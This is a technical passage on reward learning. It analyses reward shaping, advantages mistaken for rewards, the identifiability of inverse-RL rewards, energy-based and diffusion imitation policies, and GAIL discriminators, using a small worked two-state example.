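Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of addition comes with this guarantee unless one assumes more about the problem. For undiscounted tasks, lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that the additions must sum to 0 around every loop. The bicycle's bonuses fail this condition because they sum to 3 around its loop.

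A state offset is generally not of this form, because it adds the same number to every action in a state, wherever the action leads. Suppose some potential Φ could produce an offset of −3 in B and 0 in A. Both actions in B end the run, so shaping adds 0 − Φ(B) to their scores, and Φ(B) must be 3. Taking in A also ends the run, and its score must not change, so Φ(A) must be 0. But waiting leads from A to B, so shaping would add 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to its score, while the offset adds nothing. If we also add 2.7 to the score for waiting, the return from waiting and then collecting becomes 3.7 + 0.9 × (−2) = 1.9, as it was originally.

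Shaping can still greatly affect how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one whose initial action values come from the potential. The potential therefore works like a first guess at the values, and the worse the guess, the more the learner has to correct.

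### The advantage is a shaped reward

The best first guess would be the true state values, and Ng and colleagues singled out V* as a particularly desirable potential. With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for an action is

r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V*(s′) − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which is the advantage. In the worked problem, waiting gets 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 1.8 = 0 and taking gets 1 + 0 − 1.8 = −0.8, the same advantages as before. Summed along the three possible runs, they give 0 for waiting and collecting, −0.8 for taking, and −1.8 for waiting and leaving. The true returns are 1.8, 1 and 0. Every total is exactly 1.8 too low, so an agent trained on the advantages in this environment learns the optimal policy.

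The log-probabilities of a soft-optimal expert work the same way. At temperature 1 they are the true reward shaped by the soft state value, so each run's total is 2.251 lower than its true return. For example, waiting and then collecting totals −0.337 + 0.9 × (−0.127) = −0.451, which is 1.8 − 2.251. These exact matches require exact probabilities and the expert's own discount. A large-margin classifier's scores have arbitrary offsets, so their totals aren't guaranteed to match the true returns in this way.

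*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct argument for using the advantage as a reward. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so no policy can have a return above 0, and an agent that always picks an action with a reward of 0 gets a return of 0. Greedy choice is therefore optimal for any reward whose maximum is 0 in every state, whatever the discount or dynamics.

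### When waiting no longer leads to B

That the dynamics make no difference is a drawback once the environment changes. Take the changed problem again, where waiting ends the run with no reward. The learned numbers still come from the old problem:

| Numbers used as the reward | Wait | Take | Choice in the original problem | Choice if waiting ends the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | Wait | Take |
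| Advantage | 0 | −0.8 | Wait | Wait |
| Log-probability | −0.34 | −1.25 | Wait | Wait |
| Classifier's implied reward | 0.1 | 0 | Wait | Wait |

The advantage of waiting still includes 0.9 × 2, the discounted value of reaching B, even though waiting no longer leads there. The log-probability likewise includes 0.9 × 2.127. The implied reward subtracts a value for B, and is wrong only because the classifier's scores are not the true action values.

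Milder changes also cause problems. If waiting leads to B with probability p and otherwise ends the run, waiting is worth 1.8p, so it is better than taking only when p is above 0.56. An agent trained on the old advantages waits whatever the value of p. Because the maximum advantage in each state is 0, an agent trained on exact advantages learns the old policy under any dynamics with the same states and actions. Using them as a reward in a new environment is therefore no better than copying the expert.

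This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which holds for all dynamics but requires a shaping term that uses the state the agent actually reaches. If we keep V* as the potential but recompute the term for the new problem, waiting gets 0 + 0 − 1.8 = −1.8 and taking still gets −0.8, so taking is correctly better by 1. An advantage table instead stores one number per action, already averaged over the next states of the old problem.

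Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call that second step S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They define it as any change to a reward that preserves each action's expected reward under given dynamics. Such a change can move reward from one possible next state to another, and it can set the reward for an impossible step to any value. In the original problem, waiting never ends the run. The shaped reward for that impossible step is −1.8 and the advantage table gives 0, but no experience in the original problem could reveal the difference.

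Trained neural networks show a similar dependence on the environment in which they learned. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, study language-model agents and their harnesses, the software that presents a task to the model and carries out its actions. They trained a small model by reinforcement learning under each of six harnesses for simple web tasks. The tasks were small enough for them to compute the soft-optimal policy exactly and compare the model's log-probabilities, after subtracting each state's average, with the optimal ones. Training reduced the error by 69% to 90%, and the model trained under a given harness had the lowest error under that harness.

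One of the new harnesses let the agent make two clicks in a single decision. This slightly raised the best achievable return, but a model trained without the two-click option did worse under the new harness because its learned preferences had not changed. After further training under the new harness, the model did better than it had originally. These experiments used known task success as the reward and had no demonstrations, so they show how log-probabilities depend on a training environment but not how an imitation learner would perform.

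A model can fail when the environment changes even if the dynamics stay the same. When Mu and colleagues reversed the order of the fields in the model's input, every optimal decision stayed the same, but the model's most probable action changed in 52% of states and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. The calculations in the worked problem assume that a learned table of scores stays fixed when the environment changes, but a neural network's scores can change with how the input is presented.

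### Advantages learned from preferences and mistaken for rewards

Knox and colleagues studied what happens when someone trains an agent on learned advantages in the belief that they are rewards. Their data are preferences, not demonstrations. In preference learning, a person compares two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. A model then learns a number g for each step, so that

probability of preferring the first segment = logistic(total g of the first − total g of the second)

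where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The usual assumption is that people compare the rewards collected within the segments, which makes g a reward.

Knox and colleagues think that people more often judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of optimal decisions. In a task where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, one segment might go two steps towards the goal and another two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so a person judging by reward alone would have no preference. But the second segment has a regret of 4, because the agent wastes two steps and then needs two more to get back, and most people would prefer the first. Earlier work by Knox and others found that the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better than total reward did.

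Regret is the negative of the summed optimal advantages. Both models use the formula above, so fitting it to the same preferences gives the same g under either assumption. If people judge by regret, g approximates the optimal advantage, even if the engineer calls it a reward and trains an agent on it.

This mistake would do no harm in the original environment if the advantages were exact, but learned advantages have errors, and their maximum in a state is usually not 0. Comparisons between equally long segments also don't determine the overall level of g, because adding a constant to every g leaves them unchanged. When runs can end at different times, that level can determine whether the agent tries to finish. If some loop through the states has even a slightly positive total, an undiscounted agent can repeat it forever and collect unlimited reward. If every loop has a negative total, the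 agent will end the run even where continuing would earn more true reward.

One fix is to add imaginary steps with a reward of 0 after the end of each run and include them in the segments that people compare, which gives the scores a fixed reference point. In 30 randomly generated gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares, including these steps greatly improved the policies trained on g as a reward and moved the highest g in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. It did not noticeably affect policies that simply choose the action with the highest g, because adding the same constant to every action's score doesn't change which is highest.

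Knox and colleagues used a program to generate all the preferences in these experiments from known advantages, which let them check the theory closely. In 90 small gridworlds, they shifted the learned numbers so that the maximum in each state was exactly 0, and the difference between greedy choice and training on g disappeared.

In a preprint of the paper, Knox and colleagues (2023) also tested the prediction about loops without this shift, using 1,080 runs that combined the 90 gridworlds with different amounts and kinds of preference data. The two uses of g performed equally well in 93% of the runs, so the mistake made no difference there. In 73 of the other 75 runs, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which use would do better, and in the remaining two both policies were near-optimal. The percentage is weak evidence of how often the problem would arise elsewhere, because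 these gridworlds had at most ten squares and a third of them were built so that going on for ever was optimal.

In 100 gridworlds, agents learned faster from the learned advantages, mistakenly used as a reward, than from the true reward, as one would expect from a reward shaped by something close to V*. Simply choosing the action with the highest learned advantage did better still, because it needs no further training.

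The main argument for using g greedily is that if g is an advantage, the action with the highest g is already the best estimate of the optimal action. Reinforcement learning on top of it uses computation and experience to find the same policy, and risks loops along the way. Knox and colleagues don't recommend shifting the maximum of g to 0 either. Someone confident enough that g is an advantage to make the shift could choose actions greedily instead, and if the preferences came from rewards after all, the shift could change which policies are optimal.

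They apply the same reading to language models trained on human preferences. The standard method treats each response as a one-step problem, which amounts to setting the discount to 0, even when the conversation continues. If g were a reward, this would need justification, since how good a response is may depend on what happens later in the conversation. If g is an advantage, it already includes later consequences, and the one-step treatment amounts to choosing the response with the highest advantage. This reading depends on whether people judge responses by regret.

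The argument about a maximum of 0 also applies to scores learned from demonstrations, because it doesn't depend on where the scores came from. Their levels are more uncertain, though, because the large-margin criterion leaves a separate constant free in every state, while comparing equally long segments from different states can tie those states' scores together and leave only one constant free. Training an agent on a classifier's raw scores can therefore create a bias towards or against finishing in more ways, and adding imaginary steps after the end would fix the level only for those steps.

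### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

Demonstrations alone cannot settle these constants, however many there are. For a strictly optimal expert, the set of rewards that fit is very large. Call the four rewards in the worked problem w for waiting, t for taking, c for collecting and l for leaving. Waiting and then collecting is optimal whenever

c ≥ l and w + 0.9c ≥ t

The true rewards satisfy both conditions, and so does a reward of 0 everywhere, with equality.

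In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the set of rewards that fit an expert's policy, for problems with finitely many states, a deterministic expert and a reward that depends only on the state. They then used linear programming to pick the reward that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the alternatives, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). This rule excludes the zero reward when another reward in the set separates the policies better. But it only chooses among rewards that fit, and the expert's actual reward may not separate the policies as clearly.

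A soft-optimal expert's behaviour is more informative, because the probabilities show how close each decision was. Cao and colleagues determine exactly how much remains open. Take any expert who gives every action some probability, and pick any number v(s) for each state. There is then exactly one reward for which the expert is soft-optimal and v is the soft state value:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × the expected value of v(s′)

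where α is the temperature, which they assume is known. To check this, add the discounted value of the next state to R. The result, α log π(a | s) + v(s), is the soft action value. Applying the formula for the soft state value to it gives v(s) back, because the probabilities sum to 1, and the policy that follows from it is π.

The expert's behaviour therefore leaves one free number per state. The worked problem has four rewards, but the demonstrations give only two independent probabilities, one in A and one in B, so two numbers remain free. Setting v(A) = 2.251 and v(B) = 2.127 gives the true rewards, 0, 1, 2 and 0, and setting both to 0 gives the log-probabilities. These two rewards differ only by shaping, which is why their totals along each run differed by a constant.

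The learner's choice in the changed problem depends on the free numbers. Under the formula, the reward for taking exceeds the reward for waiting by 0.9 × v(B) − 0.914. When waiting ends the run, the learner takes if v(B) is above 1.02 and waits if it is below. The true v(B) is 2.127, but values of 0 or 5 would fit the demonstrations from the original problem equally well, even if there were a million more of them.

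Choosing a constant v means assuming that the expert considers only the immediate reward. Cao and colleagues find this assumption, usually unstated, in many maximum-entropy methods that weight whole runs by the exponential of their total reward. It may do little harm when the learner stays in the expert's environment, but in a new environment it can mean attributing to the action itself whatever the expert hoped to gain later.

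Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. A given kind of data is sufficient for a given use if all the rewards that would produce the same data, even with unlimited samples, give the same result in that use. A soft-optimal expert's probabilities are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, because the rewards that would produce them differ by shaping and, if rewards can depend on the next state, by S′-redistribution. They are not sufficient for the problem in which waiting ends the run.

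Later processing cannot remove the ambiguity about which reward produced the demonstrations. If two rewards produce the same demonstrations, they also produce the same classifier, the same implied reward and the same result from any regression fitted to that implied reward. A method may still output a single reward, but its margin, penalty or choice of features then determines which one.

Mu and colleagues show that demonstrations determine even less about the reward if the learner is unsure how the expert chose or what the expert believed. Their soft-optimal agent has a reference policy, a set of default probabilities, and is penalised for departing from it. For any defaults and any dynamics, they construct a reward that produces the same behaviour. If the defaults equal the expert's observed probabilities, a reward of 0 everywhere is enough, as with the person who waits 714 times in 1,000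 out of habit. If the expert mistakenly believed that waiting ended the run, a reward of 1.914 for waiting and 1 for taking would explain the choices in A just as well as the true rewards.

### Watching the expert under other dynamics or another discount

New demonstrations can narrow the set of possible rewards if they come from a different problem with the same reward. Cao and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal expert's behaviour under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different dynamics, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this result and calls the condition on the two environments "value-distinguishing".

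In the worked problem, we can get the extra information by also watching the expert when waiting ends the run. The expert now takes with probability 0.731, so the log-probability of taking exceeds that of waiting by 1. Neither action has later consequences here, so the reward for taking must be 1 higher than the reward for waiting. In the original problem the difference in log-probability was −0.914, so the prospect of reaching B must have been worth 1.914 to the expert. Dividing by 0.9 gives v(B) = 2.127, and the formula then gives rewards of 2 for collecting and 0 for leaving. Only a constant added to both rewards in A remains undetermined, and it cannot affect any choice because no action in either problem leads to A.

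This calculation assumes that the reward for waiting does not depend on the next state. If it can, "wait and reach B" and "wait and finish" have separate rewards, and we cannot learn anything about the first by observing the second.

Changing the discount avoids that difficulty because the next states stay the same. With a discount of 0.5, the expert's log-probabilities for waiting and taking would differ by 0.063. The drop from 0.914 to 0.063 equals (0.9 − 0.5) × v(B), so v(B) is again 2.127. The calculation is this simple because both actions in B end the run, which makes v(B) the same under either discount.

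The number of demonstrations needed also depends on how different the two problems are. With 1,000 choices in A under each discount, sampling error alone gives v(B) a standard error of about 0.24, small enough to show that v(B) is above 1.02. If the second discount were 0.85 instead of 0.5, the standard error would be about 2, and the same amount of data would not be enough to determine whether to wait or take in the changed problem.

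Another option is to restrict the form of the reward. Cao and colleagues extend Kim and colleagues' 2021 results, giving conditions under which demonstrations identify a reward that ignores the action. The adversarial method AIRL can use a similar restriction. Demonstrations can contradict such an assumption. Both actions in B end the run, so if the reward depended only on the state, a soft-optimal expert would collect and leave equally often. The expert in the worked problem collects 88% of the time, which rules out that form of reward.

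## Energy functions and diffusion policies: what a learned density says

In the worked problem, a model can give each action a probability because each state has only two actions. A robot arm's joint speeds vary over a continuous range, where any exact speed has probability 0. A model of such actions learns a density instead, which gives a probability when we integrate it over a range. Many robot-learning methods store the density as an energy, and their users treat the negative energy as a value or a reward. The meaning of that number depends first on which density the model has learned.

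### Two densities and a field of arrows

The conditional density p(a | s) describes how the expert's actions are spread out in a given state. The joint density p(s, a) describes how often a state and an action occur together in the recordings. They differ by the frequency of the state:

log p(s, a) = log p(a | s) + log p(s)

The third object is the score field, the gradient of a log-density. At each action, it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Statisticians call this gradient the "score", but it is a vector, while a learned score is a single number. The joint density p(s, a) and the conditional density p(a | s) have the same gradient over actions, because their logs differ only by log p(s), which doesn't depend on the action. The two densities can still be very different when used as rewards.

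In the worked problem, 1,000 runs by the soft-optimal expert visit A 1,000 times and B 714 times, which gives these numbers:

| State and action | Log-probability of the action in its state | Log-frequency of the state | Joint log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, take | −1.251 | −0.539 | −1.790 |
| A, wait | −0.337 | −0.539 | −0.876 |
| B, collect | −0.127 | −0.876 | −1.003 |
| B, leave | −2.127 | −0.876 | −3.003 |

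The state's frequency adds 0.337 more to the score of each action in A than to the score of each action in B, although B has the higher optimal value. With the first column as the reward, waiting and then collecting beats taking by 0.8, as it does under the true reward. With the joint log-probability as the reward, waiting and then collecting wins by only 0.012, and subtracting 0.02 from every score makes taking win instead.

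Scores can shift by a constant by accident. An energy function is usually defined only up to an additive constant, and even a normalised density depends on the units. Measuring a steering angle in radians instead of degrees raises every log-density by log 57.3, or 4.05. The ranking of actions stays the same, but an agent rewarded with log-densities would receive an extra 4.05 for every step it takes.

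### How a model learns an energy

A conditional energy E defines a density by

p(a | s) = exp(−E(s, a)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the integral of exp(−E) over all actions. The negative energy is therefore the log-density plus a state offset, log Z(s). With many joints to control, the integral is too expensive to compute exactly, and *Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) describes how implicit behavioural cloning approximates it with sampled actions.

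Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, introduced that method. For every recorded action, they generate a set of counter-examples, other actions within the allowed range. The network then learns to pick out the recorded action by minimising

−log [ exp(−E(expert's action)) ÷ the sum of exp(−E) over the expert's action and the counter-examples ]

Suppose the expert's action has energy 0 and three counter-examples each have energy 2. The expert's action then gets a share of 0.711, and the loss is 0.341. Adding 5 to all four energies changes neither number, so training doesn't determine the constant offset in each state's energies. If the counter-examples are spread evenly, the negative energy that minimizes the loss is the log-density plus such an offset. If they cluster near the expert's actions, the negative energy measures how much more common an action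 is in the demonstrations than among the counter-examples.

The robot can search for the action with the lowest energy, or it can use Langevin sampling, which starts at a random action and repeatedly takes a small step toward lower energy and adds random noise. With small steps and enough time, this produces actions with probability proportional to exp(−E), so it reproduces the variety in the expert's actions as well as the most common one.

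An energy function can have several low points, which helps when several actions are good. Ordinary regression tends to average them, so if some demonstrations steer left around a tree and others steer right, it can steer into the tree. In a simulated task of pushing a block using camera images, Florence and colleagues' energy model succeeded in every trial, compared with 87% for regression. In other researchers' comparisons, published in 2026, the method averaged 22.4% success on five manipulation tasks on which newer methods exceeded 90%.

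Those newer methods mostly use denoising score matching, which avoids the integral. This technique adds random noise of a known size σ to a recorded action and trains the network to predict the displacement back to the original, divided by σ². Several original actions could have produced the same noisy one, so the best prediction is an average of these scaled displacements, which is exactly the score field of the noisy actions.

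For example, suppose an expert's one-dimensional actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. A noisy action of 2 came, on average, from an original action of 1, so the average direction back is −1. The noisy actions have variance 2, so the gradient of their log-density at 2 is −2/2, which is also −1.

Diffusion policies learn the gradient of the log density of demonstrated actions at many noise levels. To produce an action, they start from random noise and follow the gradient as the noise level falls. Most never compute an energy, because the gradient is enough to generate actions.

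### EnergyFlow: from arrows to action values

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, propose a policy called EnergyFlow that also produces an energy. They assume a soft-optimal expert, for whom log p(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α. The state value V doesn't depend on the action, so it disappears when we take the gradient over actions:

∇ log p(a | s) = ∇Q(s, a) / α

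The expert's score field is therefore the gradient of the soft action value divided by the temperature. Reversing the differentiation gives

E(s, a) = −Q(s, a)/α + c(s)

where c(s) is an unknown state offset. Although the paper's title refers to a reward, the energy gives an action value, with an unknown scale if nobody knows the temperature.

The arrows can be integrated to recover an energy only if they are the gradient of some scalar function. Suppose an action has two components, x and y, and the arrow at each point is (−y, x). These arrows run anticlockwise around the origin. If they pointed towards lower energy, the energy would have to fall at every step around a circle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible. Interpreted as preferences, the arrows would rank one action above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

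A standard diffusion network outputs the arrows directly, and its errors can include such circulation. EnergyFlow's network outputs a single number, and software differentiates it to get the arrows, which rules out circular preferences. But this consistency is weak evidence about the expert, because the gradient of any smooth positive density's logarithm has no circulation, even if the density describes actions that someone takes purely out of habit.

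On five simulated manipulation tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, EnergyFlow succeeded in 93.8% of trials on average, against 91.2% for Diffusion Policy, which used the same main network but output the arrows directly. The difference was largest on a task that involved assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, where the success rates were 84.2% and 77.2%. On five Meta-World tasks, the averages were 92.5% and 90.7%. EnergyFlow was also more robust when Ji and colleagues moved the objects further from their usual starting positions. These results measure how well the policy behaves and don't show whether the learned energy is accurate.

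Ji and colleagues tested the energy itself by using it to train new agents for 200,000 steps on two RoboMimic tasks. With the raw negative energy as the reward, the agents soon stopped improving. The remedy was to compare each action with 16 random ones:

reward(s, a) = average energy of random actions in s − E(s, a)

The unknown c(s) cancels. Agents trained on this centred reward performed almost as well as those trained on a detailed reward for the true task, and adding a reward for finishing the task worked best. On Square, where the task is to fit a nut onto a peg, agents trained on the centred reward succeeded 95.3% of the time. EnergyFlow's imitation policy had already reached the same rate without reinforcement learning, so the energy was good enough to train a new agent but gave no visible improvement over imitation.

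A simple explanation for the failure of the raw energy is that c(s) was arbitrary, so an agent could collect reward by staying wherever c(s) happened to be low. Ji and colleagues instead attribute the failure to agents staying in states that are common in the demonstrations. That doesn't quite fit the formulas, because training a conditional energy doesn't determine how common a state is. They also say that the centred reward depends on transitions between states, but its formula uses only the current state and action.

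The centred reward also has an offset. It measures how much better an action is than a random one, so it is higher in states where random actions are especially bad. Good actions usually have positive rewards, which gives the agent a reason to delay finishing. That may be part of why an extra reward for finishing helped.

### When a habit looks like a preference

Under the soft-optimal assumption, an action's frequency is a measure of its value. Suppose a driver can pass an obstacle on the left or the right by equally short and safe routes, and goes left nine times in ten out of habit. The two choices have the same action value, but the density on the left is nine times as high, so the energies differ by log 9, or about 2.2.

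Under the soft-optimal assumption with a temperature of 1, going left is therefore worth 2.2 more than going right. That is false here, but we can't tell that from the recordings, just as we couldn't with the person who waits out of habit.

Using a joint density as a reward penalises the driver's less common route more than using a conditional density does. Suppose each route continues for ten more steps after the fork, and the driver's actions are equally predictable on both. The conditional log-density penalises going right only once, by 2.2 at the fork. The joint log-density also penalises each of the ten later steps by 2.2, because the states on the right are only a ninth as common as those on the left. Without discounting, the total reward for the right-hand route is 24.2 lower, even though the two routes are equally good.

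A more general model of the expert, one that includes a reference policy, could account for the habit. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such a model in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, as do Mu and colleagues. If the reference already favoured left by nine to one, the two values would be equal, but the modeller would have to know about that preference. Chen and colleagues suggest a simple reference, such as a uniform or normal distribution. With a uniform reference, the habit would again appear in Q.

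### Errors where the expert never acted

Even with a soft-optimal expert, the energy is only as accurate as the learned arrows. Ji and colleagues prove that if every arrow is off by at most η, the energy difference between two actions in a state is off by at most η times the distance between them. The proof adds up the errors along the straight line from one action to the other, so the arrows must be accurate all along that line, including at actions the expert never took.

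Ji and colleagues consider this condition mild because networks with bounded weights are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs can't change arbitrarily fast. But Lipschitz continuity limits how fast an error can vary, not its size. For example, a network that always output an arrow of length 0 would be Lipschitz continuous but wrong almost everywhere.

The two routes show how much can depend on the untested region. Suppose the driver's steering clusters around −1 for left and +1 for right, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each cluster. Near each cluster, the arrows point to its centre and look the same whether the driver goes left half the time or nine times in ten. The two cases differ only near the boundary where the arrows switch from pointing to one cluster to pointing to the other. This boundary is at 0 for equal frequencies and at 0.011 for nine to one. The arrows on either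 side are so large that this small shift accounts for the whole energy difference of 2.2. The boundary is about ten standard deviations from both clusters, so no realistic set of recordings would contain an action there.

Training with more noise helps, because the two clusters then overlap and the network can learn their proportions. A diffusion policy starts from high noise, so it can reproduce the driver's nine-to-one split. But EnergyFlow computes its reward close to the lowest noise level, about 0.01 when the actions have a standard deviation of 1. At that level, the training actions all lie very close to recorded ones. The network may still carry over what it learned at higher noise levels, but the loss at the low level doesn't measure whether it does.

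A new agent tries many actions far from the recordings, and computing the centred reward involves evaluating random actions in every state. Success on two tasks shows that the reward's errors were tolerable there, but not that they were small everywhere. The reward also depended on the noise level at which Ji and colleagues computed it. Success on Square was 95.3% at their usual setting but 72.6% with noise of about 0.3.

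### Joint densities as rewards

In *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, Liu, He and colleagues (2021) deliberately use the joint density of states and actions. Their method, EBIL, first learns an energy for recorded state–action pairs by denoising, then freezes it. It trains an agent by reinforcement learning, with a linear function of the negative energy as the reward. A high reward means that the expert was often in that state and took that action there.

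Liu and colleagues base their justification on a distance between the agent's distribution over state–action pairs and the expert's. Minimising this distance exactly would require the agent to go where the expert's density is high and to spread its visits over different states. They instead minimise an upper bound that keeps the bonus for random actions but drops the bonus for varied states. Without the second bonus, an agent can gain by concentrating its visits on the expert's most common state.

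Suppose the expert spends 80% of the time in one place and 20% in another. An agent that copies this split averages a log-frequency of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50 per step. An agent that never leaves the first place averages log 0.8 = −0.22. If their actions are equally random, the second agent does better on EBIL's reward even though it matches the expert less closely.

Liu and colleagues met a similar problem when they learned an energy from states alone. They drew 4,000 points along a desired path for an agent moving on a plane. When they used the energy learned from these points as the reward, the agent tended to go back and forth near the start. They got it to follow the path by adding a bonus for moving along one axis.

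Another task in the EBIL paper shows how the expert's pace affects the reward. The expert moves along a line, by about 0.25 per step in the first half and 0.75 in the second, so it spends about three times as many steps on each unit of distance in the first half. The joint log-density of a state and the expert's usual action should therefore be about 1.1 (log 3) higher there, just because the expert was slower. EBIL still learned to move much as the expert did, and its learning was steadier than that of the adversarial methods GAIL and AIRL.

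EBIL's results on standard simulated control tasks were mixed. With recordings from mediocre experts, it had the highest true reward of the six imitation methods on four of five tasks. With better experts, it scored 238 at landing a spacecraft, close to the expert's 255, while the adversarial methods scored below 0. But on Hopper it scored 2,402, while the adversarial methods scored 3,118 or more, and it also scored lower than they did on a two-legged walker.

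Liu and colleagues noticed that an agent sometimes learned better from a half-trained energy function than from a fully trained one, so the best estimate of the expert's density is not always the most useful reward. An accurate density is nearly flat far from the recordings and gives an inexperienced agent little guidance there, while a less accurate one can be smoother.

In *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) learn energies at several noise levels. The agent starts with the smoothest energy and moves to sharper ones as it improves. NEAR needs no recorded actions, because its density covers pairs of successive states. NEAR reverses the sign of the energy, so a high number means the change from one state to the next resembles common changes in the recordings.

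Diwan and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to copy recorded human motion and compared NEAR with AMP, an adversarial method. They measured the average error in body pose and the smoothness of movement, without using any reward the people in the recordings might have had. The pose errors were equal for walking (0.51) and slightly lower with NEAR for running (0.62 against 0.65). AMP had lower errors on the other four motions. NEAR's smoothness was closer to the human's on four of the six motions. NEAR did poorly when it had only one recording of a motion, probably because a density is hard to estimate from so little data.

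NEAR also tended to get stuck if the recordings contained the same change of state in both directions. If stepping forward and stepping back are equally common, an agent can get a high reward at every step by alternating between them. Like EBIL's agent near the start of its path, it then makes no progress even though each step looks typical of the expert.

### A cost measured against the learner

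One way to discourage crowding is to take the learner's own distribution into account. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, do this with a method called SMILING. They train one diffusion model on the expert's states and another on the states that the learner has visited so far. To get the cost of a state, they add noise to it and let both models predict the noise:

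cost(s) = the expert model's error − the learner model's error

A high cost means that the state is more typical of the learner than of the expert. If the learner keeps returning to the same states, its model gets better at predicting the noise there and the cost rises. If both distributions match and both models are accurate, the cost is about 0 everywhere, however good or bad the states are. The cost is used to correct the current learner, and it would change with a different learner.

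SMILING has no discriminator. Both of its models learn by ordinary regression, which Wu and colleagues expect to be more stable than adversarial training. The method is still a two-player game because the learner and its cost function keep changing in response to each other.

Wu and colleagues tested SMILING on six simulated control tasks with five expert runs of 1,000 steps each, using only the recorded states. On five tasks, SMILING matched the expert and outperformed the other methods. On the sixth, making a humanoid sit, no method reached the expert's performance, but SMILING learned fastest. Wu and colleagues rescaled the costs in every batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so neither the level nor the size of the numbers had a fixed meaning. Every run lasted 1,000 steps, so the arbitrary level could not favour shorter or longer runs.

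### Choosing the missing offset

Chen and colleagues try to turn the score field into a full reward. Their method, LFIRL, trains a diffusion policy and fits a network for Q whose gradient over actions matches that field. An added margin keeps Q higher for the expert's action than for slightly altered versions of it. A second network estimates the soft state value. Chen and colleagues prove that, at this stage, even an exact match determines Q only up to an unknown offset b(s) in each state.

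LFIRL then chooses the offset b(s) to keep the squared implied rewards small along recorded steps. These steps come from runs by both the expert and a reference policy, and states that end the task must have a value of 0. After fixing the offset, LFIRL trains a network to output the implied reward.

Preferring small rewards is an assumption, like the penalties in RCAL and IQ-Learn, and in the worked problem it can lead the learner to the wrong choice. Suppose the learner knows the expert's exact log-probabilities and has equal numbers of runs by the expert and by someone who tosses a fair coin at each choice. Minimising the squared implied rewards gives B a value of 0.76, while the true soft value is 2.127. When waiting ends the run, a learner needs a value of at least 1.02 to choose correctly, so this learner would wait and earn nothing. If the four actions are weighted equally instead,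 the value is 1.11 and the learner takes. The learner's choice therefore depends on the proportions of the data, even though the expert's probabilities are the same in both cases.

The assumption worked fairly well in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which compared the recovered reward with the true one on six tasks, including mazes, a simulated kitchen and a robot hand turning a pen. LFIRL's average Pearson correlation was 0.77, and its rank correlation, which compares only the order of the rewards, was 0.85. IQ-Learn had 0.53 and 0.64 on the same tasks. LFIRL was weakest in the kitchen, with a Pearson correlation of 0.67. Leaving out b(s) made the results worse across the tasks tested, which supports the claim that the offset matters.

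LFIRL was also two to three times as fast as the fastest competing method on most tasks, because it does not retrain a policy for each candidate reward. Its results got worse with fewer demonstrations, since the arrows are reliable only near recorded actions. For the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues trained new agents on the recovered reward and found that they were competitive with agents from the other methods. They tested these agents in the original environments, not under changed dynamics.

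## Discriminator outputs as rewards, and training a new agent on them

Like SMILING, GAIL compares the learner with the expert, but it does so with a single classifier, the discriminator. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, repeat three steps:

1. The learner acts in the environment under its current policy.
2. The discriminator trains briefly on the learner's state–action pairs and the expert's, to tell which came from whom.
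3. The learner takes a small reinforcement learning step, with higher rewards for pairs that the discriminator classes as the expert's.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, moving a robot arm to a target. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL can also need up to 25 million training steps in the environment, compared with as few as 200 recorded steps from the expert.

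These results show that the learner ends up behaving well. They don't show that the discriminator has found what the expert was after.

### What the best discriminator measures

Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round.) Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of expert and learner runs, and a certain pair occurs m times in the expert's runs and n times in the learner's. That pair adds

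−m log D − n log(1 − D)

to the classifier's loss. Setting the derivative to 0 gives m/D = n/(1 − D), so the best output is

D = m / (m + n)

With continuous states and actions, the expert's density and the learner's take the place of m and n.

The table applies this to 1,000 runs of the soft-optimal expert in the worked problem. One learner tosses a fair coin at every choice, and the other always waits and then collects.

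| State and action | Expert's visits | Coin-tosser's visits | D against the coin-tosser | Second learner's visits | D against the second learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, take | 286 | 500 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| A, wait | 714 | 500 | 0.59 | 1,000 | 0.42 |
| B, collect | 629 | 250 | 0.72 | 1,000 | 0.39 |
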